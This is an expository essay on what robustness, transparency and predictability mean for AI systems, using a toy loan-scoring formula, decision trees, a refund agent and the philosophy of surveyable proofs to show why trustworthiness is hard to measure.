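# Robustness, transparency and predictability of AI behaviour: what they mean and why trustiness is hard to measure

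## What do people ask for when they ask that an AI system be robust, transparent and predictable?

Engineers, regulators and customers ask that artificial intelligence (AI) systems be robust, transparent and predictable. A robust system keeps working properly when circumstances change or when somebody tries to trick it. A transparent system lets people see how it works, and a predictable one lets them tell in advance what it will do. European policy, as *Update Opacity* (2026) summarises it, counts robustness and transparency among the marks of "trustworthy AI", along with accountability, privacy, data governance and human oversight. Many people hope that they can safely rely on a system with these qualities, but each word has several meanings, and some support that hope better than others.

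All three demands appear together in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The chapter opens with an imagined bank that uses a machine-learning program to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it withholds applicants' race from the program. Yet the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily, and in a test of ten applicants whom a human panel judged equally qualified, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

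Whether anyone can find the cause depends on the kind of program. If the bank uses a complicated neural network (a large web of simple calculations whose settings come from data), it may be nearly impossible to learn why, or even how, the program sorts applicants by race. If it uses a decision tree, which is a branching chart of questions, an auditor may discover that the program uses addresses and marks down people who were born or once lived in mostly poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also describe a simpler complaint, that no bank in the world will approve a seemingly excellent application and nobody knows why or can find out, even in principle.

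Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that when a program takes over judgements that people used to make about one another, it inherits the requirements that society placed on those people. This raises new ethical problems, whereas a robot arm that must not crush bystanders raises only new programming problems. They therefore ask that programs making such judgements be "transparent to inspection", "predictable to those they govern" and "robust against manipulation". They also want somebody to be answerable when a program fails, because an official who fears blame has an incentive to pass hard decisions to a machine.

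For predictability they offer an analogy with the courts. Under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, judges follow past decisions wherever they can, because people write contracts and make other plans based on what they expect a court to do. An engineer may find it baffling to bind the future to the past when methods keep improving, but on this view the law's job is more to give people a stable setting in which they can improve their own lives than to reach the best possible result. This is a good reason for predictability, and it does not depend on the quality of the individual decisions. But it supports making a system predictable to the borrower who wants to know whether to apply, not to the fraudster who wants to know which lie will work.

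A robust system must withstand people who deliberately search for its flaws. For example, a program that scans airline luggage for weapons must still recognise a pistol when someone packs an object beside it whose shape is meant to prevent that. Bostrom and Yudkowsky complained that this criterion seldom appeared in machine-learning journals, although it is almost the only one in information security.

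Practitioners now ask for much the same things. In interviews reported in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a respondent from telecommunications described a trustworthy system as one that delivers what people expect, "nothing more, nothing less", without interruption. Another, from educational technology, named robustness, repeatability, reliability and human oversight. The study also finds a fundamental tension between this idea of trustworthiness and how generative AI is designed to work. A text-generating program normally picks each word partly by chance, so the same request can produce different answers.

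### Models, systems and agents

Here, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a set of figures, a photograph or a customer's message, into an output. Parameters are the numbers inside the function that determine how it treats the input. Developers of most current models obtain these numbers by training rather than writing them by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters on the basis of examples.

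A small loan-scoring formula shows all of this on one line. The numbers are invented:

score = 50 + 2 × (average age of the applicant's accounts, in years) − 40 × (debt ratio) − 8 × (late payments)

The debt ratio is the share of the available credit that the applicant is using. The formula has three inputs and four parameters (50, 2, −40 and −8). To train it, the bank uses a computer to search past borrowers' records for the parameters whose scores best separate those who repaid from those who defaulted. An applicant with accounts six years old on average, half her credit in use and one late payment scores 50 + 12 − 20 − 8 = 34. The bank lends only to applicants who score 40 or more, so it turns her down. Real scoring models are larger but of the same kind. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic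 regression, a method that weights each fact about a borrower, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for the choice.

A program that answers customers for an online shop is at the other end of the scale. It uses a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and has billions of parameters, compared with four in the loan formula. The program reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes a refund, pays any refund through the shop's payment software and writes a reply.

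A program that acts in this way is an AI agent, although *The AI Agent Index* (2025) reports that no definition of the term is widely accepted. It loosely characterises agents as systems that can reach a goal without exact instructions on how to do it, affect the world with little human mediation, and act as if pursuing an objective. The international standard quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) requires only an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which, read generously, would include a thermostat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, requires more, including the ability to make plans and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The shop's agent meets all three definitions.

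Customers of the bank and the shop deal with a system, meaning a model together with the software, tools and instructions through which it acts. At the bank, the system includes the application form and the rule that sets the pass mark at 40. At the shop, it includes the written instructions on refunds, the access to order records and any filter on the replies. If the shop rewrites those instructions, the agent may start to refuse refunds it would have granted the day before, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. For this reason, the *Singapore Consensus* asks evaluators to document the version and set-up of the system they tested along with the result.

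Systems also face distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested them and those they meet in use. Lipton describes a model that researchers trained to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that made them look safe. In that case, using the model would have caused the shift. More often the shift comes from changes in the world, such as a recession after the good years on which the bank trained its formula, or a product recall that brings the shop's agent a flood of complaints unlike any in its tests.

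### What each quality is a relation between

Transparency is relative, in the same way that nobody can say whether a thing is nearby without saying what it is near to. People nevertheless speak as if they could tell whether a model is transparent by examining the model alone.

Transparency depends on the person as well as the model. The loan formula is transparent to a bank employee who has it and can do arithmetic, but opaque to the applicant if the bank keeps it secret. Definitions differ over what the person must be able to do. In the international AI standards quoted in Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a system is transparent if the relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about it. They may still not understand that information. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that transparency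 can simply mean making information available as it stands. The shop could publish every parameter of its language model without helping its customers understand it. Lipton distinguishes several levels of transparency, the strictest of which requires that a person be able to contemplate the entire model at once.

How much information a person needs from an AI system depends on what she has to do. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a partly self-driving car that fails to slow for a cyclist. Investigators need a detailed record of the car's processing, but that record would overwhelm the driver, who needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she must brake.

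Predictability depends on who is predicting. The standards that Jeon collects define it as the property that enables stakeholders to make reliable assumptions about the output, so the definition includes the people making the predictions. An employee with the loan formula and a completed application can predict every decision the bank will make, while an applicant who knows only that late payments count against her can predict a few. Predictability depends just as much on which feature of the behaviour they are trying to predict. The shop's staff may know quite well whether the agent will refund a broken kettle but have no idea how it will word the reply.

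A system is robust if some aspect of its behaviour holds up across a range of changes. The standards define robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". No machine can literally do this, so a usable claim has to name the range, such as misspelt messages, unfamiliar products or customers who lie. It also has to name what must hold up across that range, and the definitions differ on this. Bengio and colleagues define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users try to make the system do harm. If the shop's agent receives a suspicious message and hands it to a human colleague, its performance drops because it has resolved nothing, but it has stayed safe. It has therefore met Bengio and colleagues' definition but not the standards'.

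Because the relations are different, a system can have one of these qualities and lack the rest. Suppose that the bank stops using a pass mark and decides by lot, lending with a probability equal to the score in per cent. The method remains perfectly transparent, and anyone can follow each step. Nobody can predict whether the applicant with 34 points will get her loan. Nor is the method robust against borrowers who work on their scores. Lipton describes the usual trick: a customer asks for higher credit limits and spends no more than before, which lowers her debt ratio without making her any better able to repay. If the applicant halves her ratio in this way, her score rises to 44 and her chances rise with it. (Under the old pass mark of 40 the same trick would have won her the loan outright.)

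An agent can also be predictable without being transparent or robust. The shop's staff notice that the agent always pays when a customer attaches a photograph of damaged goods. They can predict this part of its behaviour very well, although none of them can follow what happens among its billions of parameters. Dishonest customers notice the same pattern and exploit it by sending in photographs of other people's broken kettles.

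The chess computer Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, was robust without being transparent or fully predictable. Its strength held up against whatever a very strong opponent tried within the rules of chess. Its programmers could not foresee its reply to a particular attack, and no person could have worked through the calculation behind a move in any reasonable time. But, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky stress, the programmers did have grounds to predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Deep Blue was therefore unpredictable in its moves but fairly predictable in its results.

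### Trust, trustworthiness and trustiness

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on a system. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) describes it as a matter of subjective acceptance. Trustworthiness is what makes a system deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. "Trustiness" is an informal word, not a technical term, for trustworthiness imagined as a single property that could be measured directly, like temperature.

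People may put a good deal of undeserved trust in a charming agent that gets refunds wrong, and may never trust a sound one. What a system needs in order to deserve trust is disputed. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* separates plain reliance from an "extra factor", the moral motives that some philosophers find in trust between people. The standards define trustworthiness more practically, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Trustworthiness is then also a relation between a system and its stakeholders, since a system may meet the bank's expectations but not the borrower's. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) likewise treats it as dependent on context, because different systems need different degrees of accuracy or fairness even within one society.

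Measuring a concept requires operationalising it, that is, replacing it with a procedure that yields a number. To measure how predictable its agent is, the shop could show 200 customer messages to ten employees, have each write down whether the agent will grant a refund, and then run the agent and calculate the percentage of correct predictions. That percentage depends on the procedure as well as on the agent. The shop has chosen employees, who know its policy, rather than customers to make the predictions, has given them only the message, and has asked for a yes or a no. The same agent could get a different percentage if any of these choices changed.

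The figure may also mean less than it seems to. If the agent refuses nine requests in ten, an employee who writes "no" every time will be right about 90 per cent of the time without knowing anything else about the agent. This is a question of validity, which the *Singapore Consensus* explains as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. When the target is an abstract concept, researchers call this construct validity.

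We at least know what sort of procedure to try for predictability, but before designing one for trustiness we would have to decide which qualities to count. The standards list twelve characteristics of trustworthiness as examples, including reliability, privacy, usability and transparency, but not robustness or predictability, though the same standard defines both. According to an accompanying note, which characteristics apply depends on the sector, product and technology.

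## What does it mean for a person to survey a model whole?

The strictest definition of transparency requires that one person be able to take in the whole model, and large models are too big to meet this requirement. Lipton describes transparency as some understanding of how a model works, and he looks for it in the whole model, in its parts and in the procedure that trained it. Later surveys and benchmark studies have adopted his account.

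### Three levels of transparency

Lipton calls transparency of the whole model "simulatability". As a practical test, he suggests that a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A bank employee can do this with the loan formula, because she needs only three multiplications and three additions or subtractions to get from the applicant's details to the score of 34.

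Decomposability, or transparency of the parts, requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. For example, a branch of a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In the loan formula, the 8 is the number of points an applicant loses for a late payment. If the bank instead used three unlabelled figures about each applicant, bought from a data broker, an employee could still do the arithmetic, so the formula would still be simulatable, but she wouldn't know what the numbers meant.

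Lipton warns that even parameters with an obvious meaning can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the parameter for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those inputs, vaccination may appear to raise the risk, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated.

The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For a linear model such as the loan formula, mathematicians can prove that training ends at a unique solution, even on new data. A bank that retrains its formula every month therefore knows that training will settle on one set of parameters, but not whether those parameters will be fair. Lipton wrote in 2016 that no such guarantee existed for deep neural networks and that nobody understood how their powerful training procedures worked.

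*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) treats the three levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is false on Lipton's definitions. The formula with anonymous inputs is simulatable but not decomposable, and a person can do the sums of a tiny neural network even if nobody can prove where its training will end. The claim is more plausible on the paper's own definition of "algorithmic transparency", which is mainly the ability to follow how a model gets from input to output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way and applies it to a method that judges each new case by the most similar stored cases. Anyone can understand that procedure, but the model includes all the stored cases and may be as large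 as the bank's archive.

Lipton argues that no family of models is inherently transparent. A linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues likewise do not count systems with too many rules as simulatable, but they do count a single perceptron. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and gives one of two answers depending on whether the total passes a threshold. The loan formula with its pass mark of 40 has this form, so it is also a neural network, which makes it no harder to follow.

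The history of AI supports Lipton's point. Many AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were "expert systems", made of rules that people wrote by hand. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, the rules became so complex that users could not easily understand them, and computer scientists had to look for ways to make the systems understandable.

Lipton also says that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) similarly observes that many of our brain processes are inaccessible to us, even though we can track their inputs and outputs. Strict transparency is therefore a higher standard than the one people apply to loan officers. That higher standard is somewhat justified because a bank can apply one flawed formula to every applicant in the country, while a loan officer's flawed judgment affects only the applicants she sees.

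### One decision and the whole tree

Lipton suggests that his test, simulatability, may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The effort of taking in the whole model may differ greatly from the effort of following one output, and decision trees show this difference best.

Take a tree in which every decision requires 20 yes-or-no tests. Each test splits the path in two, so a full tree of this depth has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves (the end points that hold the decisions) and 1,048,575 tests leading to them. If an employee needs five seconds to read a test and look up the answer, she can follow one applicant's path in 100 seconds. Reading every test once would take her about 1,456 hours, or 182 working days of eight hours, and by the end she would hardly remember the beginning. Each decision is easy to follow, but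 nobody can survey the tree. (Training rarely fills every branch, so these figures are the maximum for that depth.)

One more level would add a single test to each path but double the number of leaves, so as a tree grows, the effort of surveying all of it rises much faster than the effort of following one path. Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish a local explanation, which covers a particular decision, from a global one, which covers the whole algorithm. A rejected applicant can use a local explanation to check the 20 answers on her path and object if one of them is wrong. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree ever treats two similar people differently because of their addresses needs to know about the other paths as well.

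Conversely, a tiny rule can take a long time to run. One such rule starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until it reaches 1. Anybody can memorise this rule, but the only obvious way to find out how many steps a number takes is to carry them out. The number 26 takes 10 steps, while 27 takes 111.

Large language models are too large for a person to survey whole on either measure. The French company Mistral AI reports that its October 2026 model, Mistral Large 4, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and uses only the active parameters for each token. The total count corresponds roughly to Lipton's first subtype and the active count to his second.

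A person who did one multiplication for each active parameter in Mistral Large 4, at one per second and without sleeping, would need about 1,550 years to work out one token, and a reply usually has hundreds. Reading all the parameters at the same speed would take about 33,000 years. The tree of depth 20 is more than 50,000 times as large as a single path through it, so a person can still follow one decision. A person can't work out even one token of Mistral Large 4, because the whole model is only about 21 times as large as its active part.

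| Model | Work for one output | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Loan formula | 6 steps of arithmetic | 4 parameters |
| Full decision tree, depth 2 | 2 tests | 3 tests and 4 leaves |
| Full decision tree, depth 6 | 6 tests | 63 tests and 64 leaves |
| Full decision tree, depth 20 | 20 tests | 1,048,575 tests and 1,048,576 leaves |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 49 billion active parameters per token | about 1.05 trillion parameters |

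These figures show only that a person could not survey the model by working through it as it stands. Researchers might still be able to understand such a model in parts, with tools.

### Surveyable proofs

Philosophers of mathematics debated what it takes to survey a proof long before neural networks were a concern. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, which his editors published in 1956 from notes of 1937 to 1944, Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a proof must be *übersichtlich*, which translators render as "perspicuous" or "surveyable". He meant that people must be able to reproduce a proof easily and to tell for certain when they are seeing the same proof again.

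Wittgenstein was thinking of Bertrand Russell's project of deriving arithmetic from logic. In purely logical notation, the proof of an ordinary sum with large numbers becomes a very long string of symbols. A reader has to count the symbols to check that she has copied them correctly, so she relies on the arithmetic that the proof was supposed to support.

The issue became practical in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand small arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest map needing a fifth colour must contain at least one of them. The computer then checked, in more than a thousand hours of running time, that no such map could contain any of them, so no such map exists.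 A mathematician can read the argument that connects the two parts, but nobody has worked through the computer's part by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) argues that proofs are convincing, surveyable and open to formal statement, and that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem is not surveyable. Mathematicians believe the computer's part because they have evidence that computers are reliable, much as physicists trust an instrument. Tymoczko concludes that anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept a changed idea of proof, one that allows something like an experiment. He compares this to imaginary Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Unlike the Martians, we have good grounds for our trust, though they are empirical.

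Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. Surveying is a way to find out whether an argument is a proof. Having a computer do some of the checking adds a new way to find out, without changing the idea of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that the empirical element wasn't new either. Anyone who does a long calculation on paper, or accepts a colleague's, assumes that the person doing it worked reliably.

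Teller's reply seems right about proofs, but it doesn't follow that a machine's check gives a person everything she would get from surveying the proof herself. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that the program Coq could verify down to the smallest logical step. Coq's check made errors far less likely, since most of the trust now rests on the program's small core, and many people have used Coq for other proofs. But the check didn't make it any easier for a person to hold the whole argument in mind.

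In *The Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2006), O. Bradley Bassler distinguishes local from global surveyability, which is roughly the difference between following each step of a proof and grasping the proof as a whole. René Descartes had already described how to get from one to the other in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*. He advised running through a long chain of reasoning repeatedly, until one passes from the first link to the last so quickly that one hardly relies on memory and seems to see everything at once. This may work for a two-page proof, but it won't work for a thousand hours of computing.

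Checking every part in turn comes close to surveying the whole when the question is whether a proof is valid. A proof is valid if each step follows from what came before, so a reader who checks every step without making a mistake has checked the proof. But many of the things people want to know about a model do not depend on each of its parts separately.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a late payment can ever help an applicant. In the loan formula it can't, and she sees this immediately from the minus sign in front of the 8. In the tree of depth 20 it might, even if every test looks sensible by itself. Two applicants who differ only by one late payment may separate at some test and go through different tests from there, and the one with the worse record may get the loan. The auditor could read all 1,048,575 tests and still miss this, because she has to compare the branches with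 one another.

A computer could quickly make the comparison for her. She would then know the answer the way mathematicians know the four-colour theorem, by relying on a program. This is often good enough, but she gets answers only to the questions she thinks to ask, whereas someone who surveys the loan formula may notice something odd that they weren't looking for.

### Opacity in simulations and computer programs

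Philosophers of science encountered a similar problem in computer simulations, such as those of the climate. They usually start from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel 2020) quotes from a 2009 work. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". An element is relevant if it affects what she can know through the process.

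This definition is in one way more lenient than Lipton's, since a person need not know everything. A bank employee can ignore the electronics of the computer that runs the loan formula. But with a large neural network, nobody can easily tell which of the billions of parameters are relevant to a given reply.

Humphreys also distinguishes plain opacity from essential opacity, where a person's nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements. The tree of depth 20 is opaque to an auditor at first, but not essentially opaque, because she could read all of it in about nine months of ordinary working weeks. If every parameter of Mistral Large 4 is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to any human being. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This fits the trees, since increasing the depth from 12 to 13 doesn't turn a transparent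 model into an opaque one.

Researchers differ on whether opacity lies in the system or in the person. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use the word for both. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts trace opacity to the person's limitations, such as a lack of technical skill, although some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources. Simulatability, at least, depends on both the system and the person, because the tree's million leaves are an obstacle only to someone who reads slowly and forgets.

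Creel considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people who build and use computational systems, leaving out opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training. Her examples include physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, where software discards all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. The physicists were considering neural networks for this job, and some called the idea "a nightmare" because they could not reconstruct why the software kept one collision and discarded another.

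She also corrects Humphreys, who described opaque processes as too fast for people to follow. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can examine it afterwards. Lipton's "reasonable time" should therefore mean the time a person needs to examine the calculation.

Creel then distinguishes three forms of transparency, and a system may have any of them without the others:

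- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, in the sense of the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

A machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that results from it. Creel points out that Lipton's algorithmic transparency covers only the training algorithm, while functional transparency covers both. Hand-written programs can also lack functional transparency. Climate modellers, for example, join many smaller models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and make them work together with "kludges", local fixes that have no basis in theory. Enough kludges may change the algorithm that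 the program carries out, so that the manual no longer describes it accurately.

Structural transparency covers the software that implements a model, which Lipton leaves out because he discusses models as mathematical objects. The loan formula contains no rule for missing information. Suppose the bank's code treats a blank under "late payments" as zero. If the record of the applicant's one late payment goes missing, she scores 50 + 12 − 20 = 42 instead of 34 and gets the loan. An employee could survey the entire formula and still not foresee this, because the cause is in the code.

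Run transparency also requires the employee to know what happened when the program ran. If a clerk enters the age of the applicant's accounts as 72 months in a field meant for years, the program multiplies 72 by 2 and gives a score of 166, even though neither the formula nor the code contains a mistake. If a language model picks its words partly by chance, a record of the run would have to include the random choices, or nobody could reproduce the reply. Lipton's levels apply to the model, and Creel's second and third forms cover much of what he leaves out about the surrounding system.

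### How small is small enough?

Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. A strict judge might allow one minute for going through a model, and a very generous one might allow a working year of 1,760 hours, which is about 100,000 times as long. The tree of depth 20 would take 1,456 hours, so whether it passes is a matter of opinion. One token from Mistral Large 4 would take more than 7,000 working years, so that model fails even under the generous limit.

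Lipton needs the time limit because, as Honegger (2018) notes in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, almost any model would count as interpretable if people had unlimited time. Honegger suggests that a linear model is simulatable for a person of normal cognition if it has at most two variables, and a decision tree if it has a depth of at most two and four leaves.

This is strict enough to exclude the loan formula, which has three input variables, although a clerk with a pencil can work out a score in under a minute. Honegger links the difficulty of simulating a model to the limits of short-term memory, which is sensible if a person must hold the whole model in her head. But he only suggests the numbers, without testing them on people, and he accepts that how simple a model must be depends on the user.

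Billa and colleagues set a much looser limit when they compared 16 supposedly interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They capped ordinary decision trees at a depth of 6 because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes (tests and leaves together) and be hard to interpret. A full tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves, 16 times as many as Honegger allows. The study also treats mathematical formulas found by computer search as candidates for simulatability, and its search settings allowed formulas of size up to 70. A reader may not find such a formula as easy to follow as a small tree.

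The cut-offs are therefore arbitrary in that nobody has derived them from evidence about what people can do. A benchmark still needs some limit, just as a road needs a speed limit even though nothing changes at exactly 50 kilometres per hour. But passing the benchmark does not show that a model is simulatable. Billa and colleagues use the number of nodes in a tree, or of non-zero parameters in a linear model, as a stand-in for interpretability, and they compare models this way only within one family. They also say that no universally accepted and objective measure of interpretability exists. Experiments are needed to find out how well people can predict the output of models of different sizes.

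In the same study, a method that searches for the smallest adequate tree produced much sparser trees than the ordinary method but needed up to a hundred times as much computing time.

A deeper objection is that a person may be able to carry out a calculation without understanding why it gives the result it does. The philosopher Beisbart defines a method as opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By this standard, a model that a person can step through may still be opaque.

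How serious the objection is depends on which "why" a person means. If the applicant asks why she scored 34, the employee can explain from the loan formula that using half her credit took off 20 points and the late payment took off 8. With the tree of depth 20, a rejected applicant can read the 20 answers on her path and simulate the decision completely, but she still can't tell which answers mattered or what to change. A different answer to the third test would have led her through 17 other tests.

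If she asks instead why applicants lose 40 points for using all their credit, even the loan formula doesn't explain it. The employee can only reply that this number best separated good borrowers from bad ones in the bank's records. Heavy debt may cause people to default, or it may just be common among people who default for some other reason. The pneumonia model that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma raises the same problem. A doctor who could survey that model would see that asthma lowered the estimate and would rightly become suspicious, but to find out why it did, she would still have to look at how the hospital treated those patients.

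## What does it mean for a system's behaviour to be predictable?

One reason to survey a model is to know in advance what it will do. People can also predict a system without seeing inside it, as the shop's staff do when they expect the agent to pay because a customer has attached a photograph. Whether a system is predictable depends on who is predicting, what they are predicting, what information and effort they can use, and how far ahead they are looking.

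### Filling in the blanks

To build a chess computer that would win, for example, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting how it would play. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain, they could not store a good move for every position, because chess has far too many positions. Even if they could have, the program would have played no better than they did, and none of them was a world champion. Deep Blue was stronger because it worked out the consequences of its moves more accurately than they could. A programmer who could name its every move in advance could have beaten Kasparov herself.

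Whether a system is predictable depends on what is being predicted, who is predicting it and what resources they have. When Deep Blue had only one legal move, anyone who knew the rules could predict it. Someone with the program, a pencil and unlimited time could in principle have worked out its other moves. The result of the game was easier to predict than the next move, although people usually expect the near future to be easier to predict than the distant future.

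Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set out a research programme on such questions in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Their examples range from a single request to a model that nobody has built yet:

| Who predicts | What they predict | From what information | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers in a self-driving car | Whether the car will arrive safely | Route, weather, traffic, state of the car | One journey |
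| A team that cleans up data | Whether a language model will reformat an entry correctly | Features of the entry and of the model | A moment |
| A software firm | How many working hours an AI assistant will save | The firm's tasks and programmers | Six months |
| An AI company | How accurate its next model will be | Planned computing power, data and number of parameters | Until it has trained the model |

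Answering one of these questions well may not help with another. Developers can predict a language model's average error on new text quite well from the computing power, data and parameters they plan to use, but this doesn't tell them which questions the model will get wrong.

### Predicting success instead of output

The programme concentrates on predicting "validity indicators" rather than everything a system does. These are measurable outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a reply is safe or how long it takes to arrive. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants something original, and would have no use for the model if its staff could predict every word. But the staff do want to know in advance whether the speech will follow their outline and contain nothing offensive.

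Predicting a system's output and predicting whether that output will be valid are different problems, and either can be harder. Deep Blue's moves were harder to predict than its success. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also describes the opposite case, a classifier that always gives the same answer. For example, a spam filter that labels every message "not spam" is as simple as a model can be. It easily passes Lipton's test of simulatability, and anyone can predict its output. But to predict which of its answers will be wrong, a person has to work out which messages are spam, which is the problem the filter was supposed to solve.

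Sometimes people need to predict the decision itself. A borrower, for example, mostly wants to know whether the bank will lend, not whether lending would be the right decision. The programme's definition can cover this case too, if the outcome to predict is "the bank lends".

### The smallest expected error

The definition measures unpredictability, so lower numbers are better. In its simplest form, for requests that do not affect one another, it is:

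Q(p, E, F_b) = the minimum, over all predictors p̂ in F_b, of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

- i is a task, such as a customer's message, s is a system and u is a user. E describes how often each combination of them occurs.
- V is the validity indicator, for example 1 if the agent settles the request correctly and 0 if it does not. The value that V turns out to have is v, and p gives the true probability of each value.
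- p̂ is a predictor, which takes in the task, the system and the user and gives a probability for each value of V.
- F_b is the family of predictors that somebody can build within a budget b, meaning limits on things like computing power, time and data.
- S is a scoring rule, which compares the forecast with the outcome and gives a penalty. A common choice is the squared error, or Brier score. A forecast of 0.9 then costs 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

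Unpredictability is the smallest average penalty that any predictor within the resource limit can achieve. The full definition replaces i, s and u with the whole history of tasks, systems, users and results, and V with its value h steps in the future, so it can also cover users who change what they ask for after a few failures.

Because the definition takes a minimum, testing one predictor gives only an upper limit on that minimum. If the predictor does badly, a better one may still exist. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 per cent of journeys. One does worse on winding roads and another in fog, so a simple formula with a single input can predict either well. Two others require a formula with both inputs. The last two fail in patterns that no such formula captures, although a more complicated one might.

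Experiments show how much a predictor's information matters. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. They counted a problem as a success if the most common of the model's five answers was correct, and tried to predict success before the model had written anything. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

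At low reasoning effort, a predictor that used only the length of the question scored 0.62, and one that used the question's words scored 0.68. A weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing the question) scored 0.78. At high effort, the model solved 92.0 per cent of the problems, up from 86.6 per cent, but the weighted sum's score fell to 0.64.

The model seems to have become better and less predictable at the same time. But the simplicity of the weighted sum may explain much of the apparent fall in predictability, because a small neural network using the same activations scored 0.79 at low effort and 0.76 at high effort. I think this evidence is weak, since the network scored only 0.67 at medium effort. It also did much worse than the weighted sum on another set of problems, where the task was to predict how often the model would succeed.

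### Two agents that succeed four times in five

Suppose the shop tries out two agents, each of which settles 80 per cent of requests correctly. The patchy agent fails on all orders from abroad, which make up a fifth of requests, and on nothing else. The erratic agent fails on a random fifth of requests, so nobody can tell from a request whether it will get that request wrong.

For the patchy agent, a predictor only has to check the address. It forecasts 0 for orders from abroad and 1 for all others, and is always right, so the average penalty is 0.

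For the erratic agent, the predictor can do no better than give the same forecast, r, for every request. The agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, at a penalty of (1 − r)², and fails 20 per cent of the time, at a penalty of r². The average penalty is

0.8 × (1 − r)² + 0.2 × r² = 0.16 + (r − 0.8)²

The expected penalty is smallest, at 0.16, when r is 0.8, the true probability. For a predictor that always forecast success, it would be 0.20. Scoring rules that favour the true probability are called "proper". The definition needs a proper rule because otherwise a predictor could improve its score by misreporting the odds.

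The shop can use the patchy agent by sending orders from abroad to a human. The agent will then make no mistakes on the remaining 80 per cent. With the erratic agent, the shop doesn't know which requests to divert, and however many it diverts, the agent will still get about one in five of the rest wrong.

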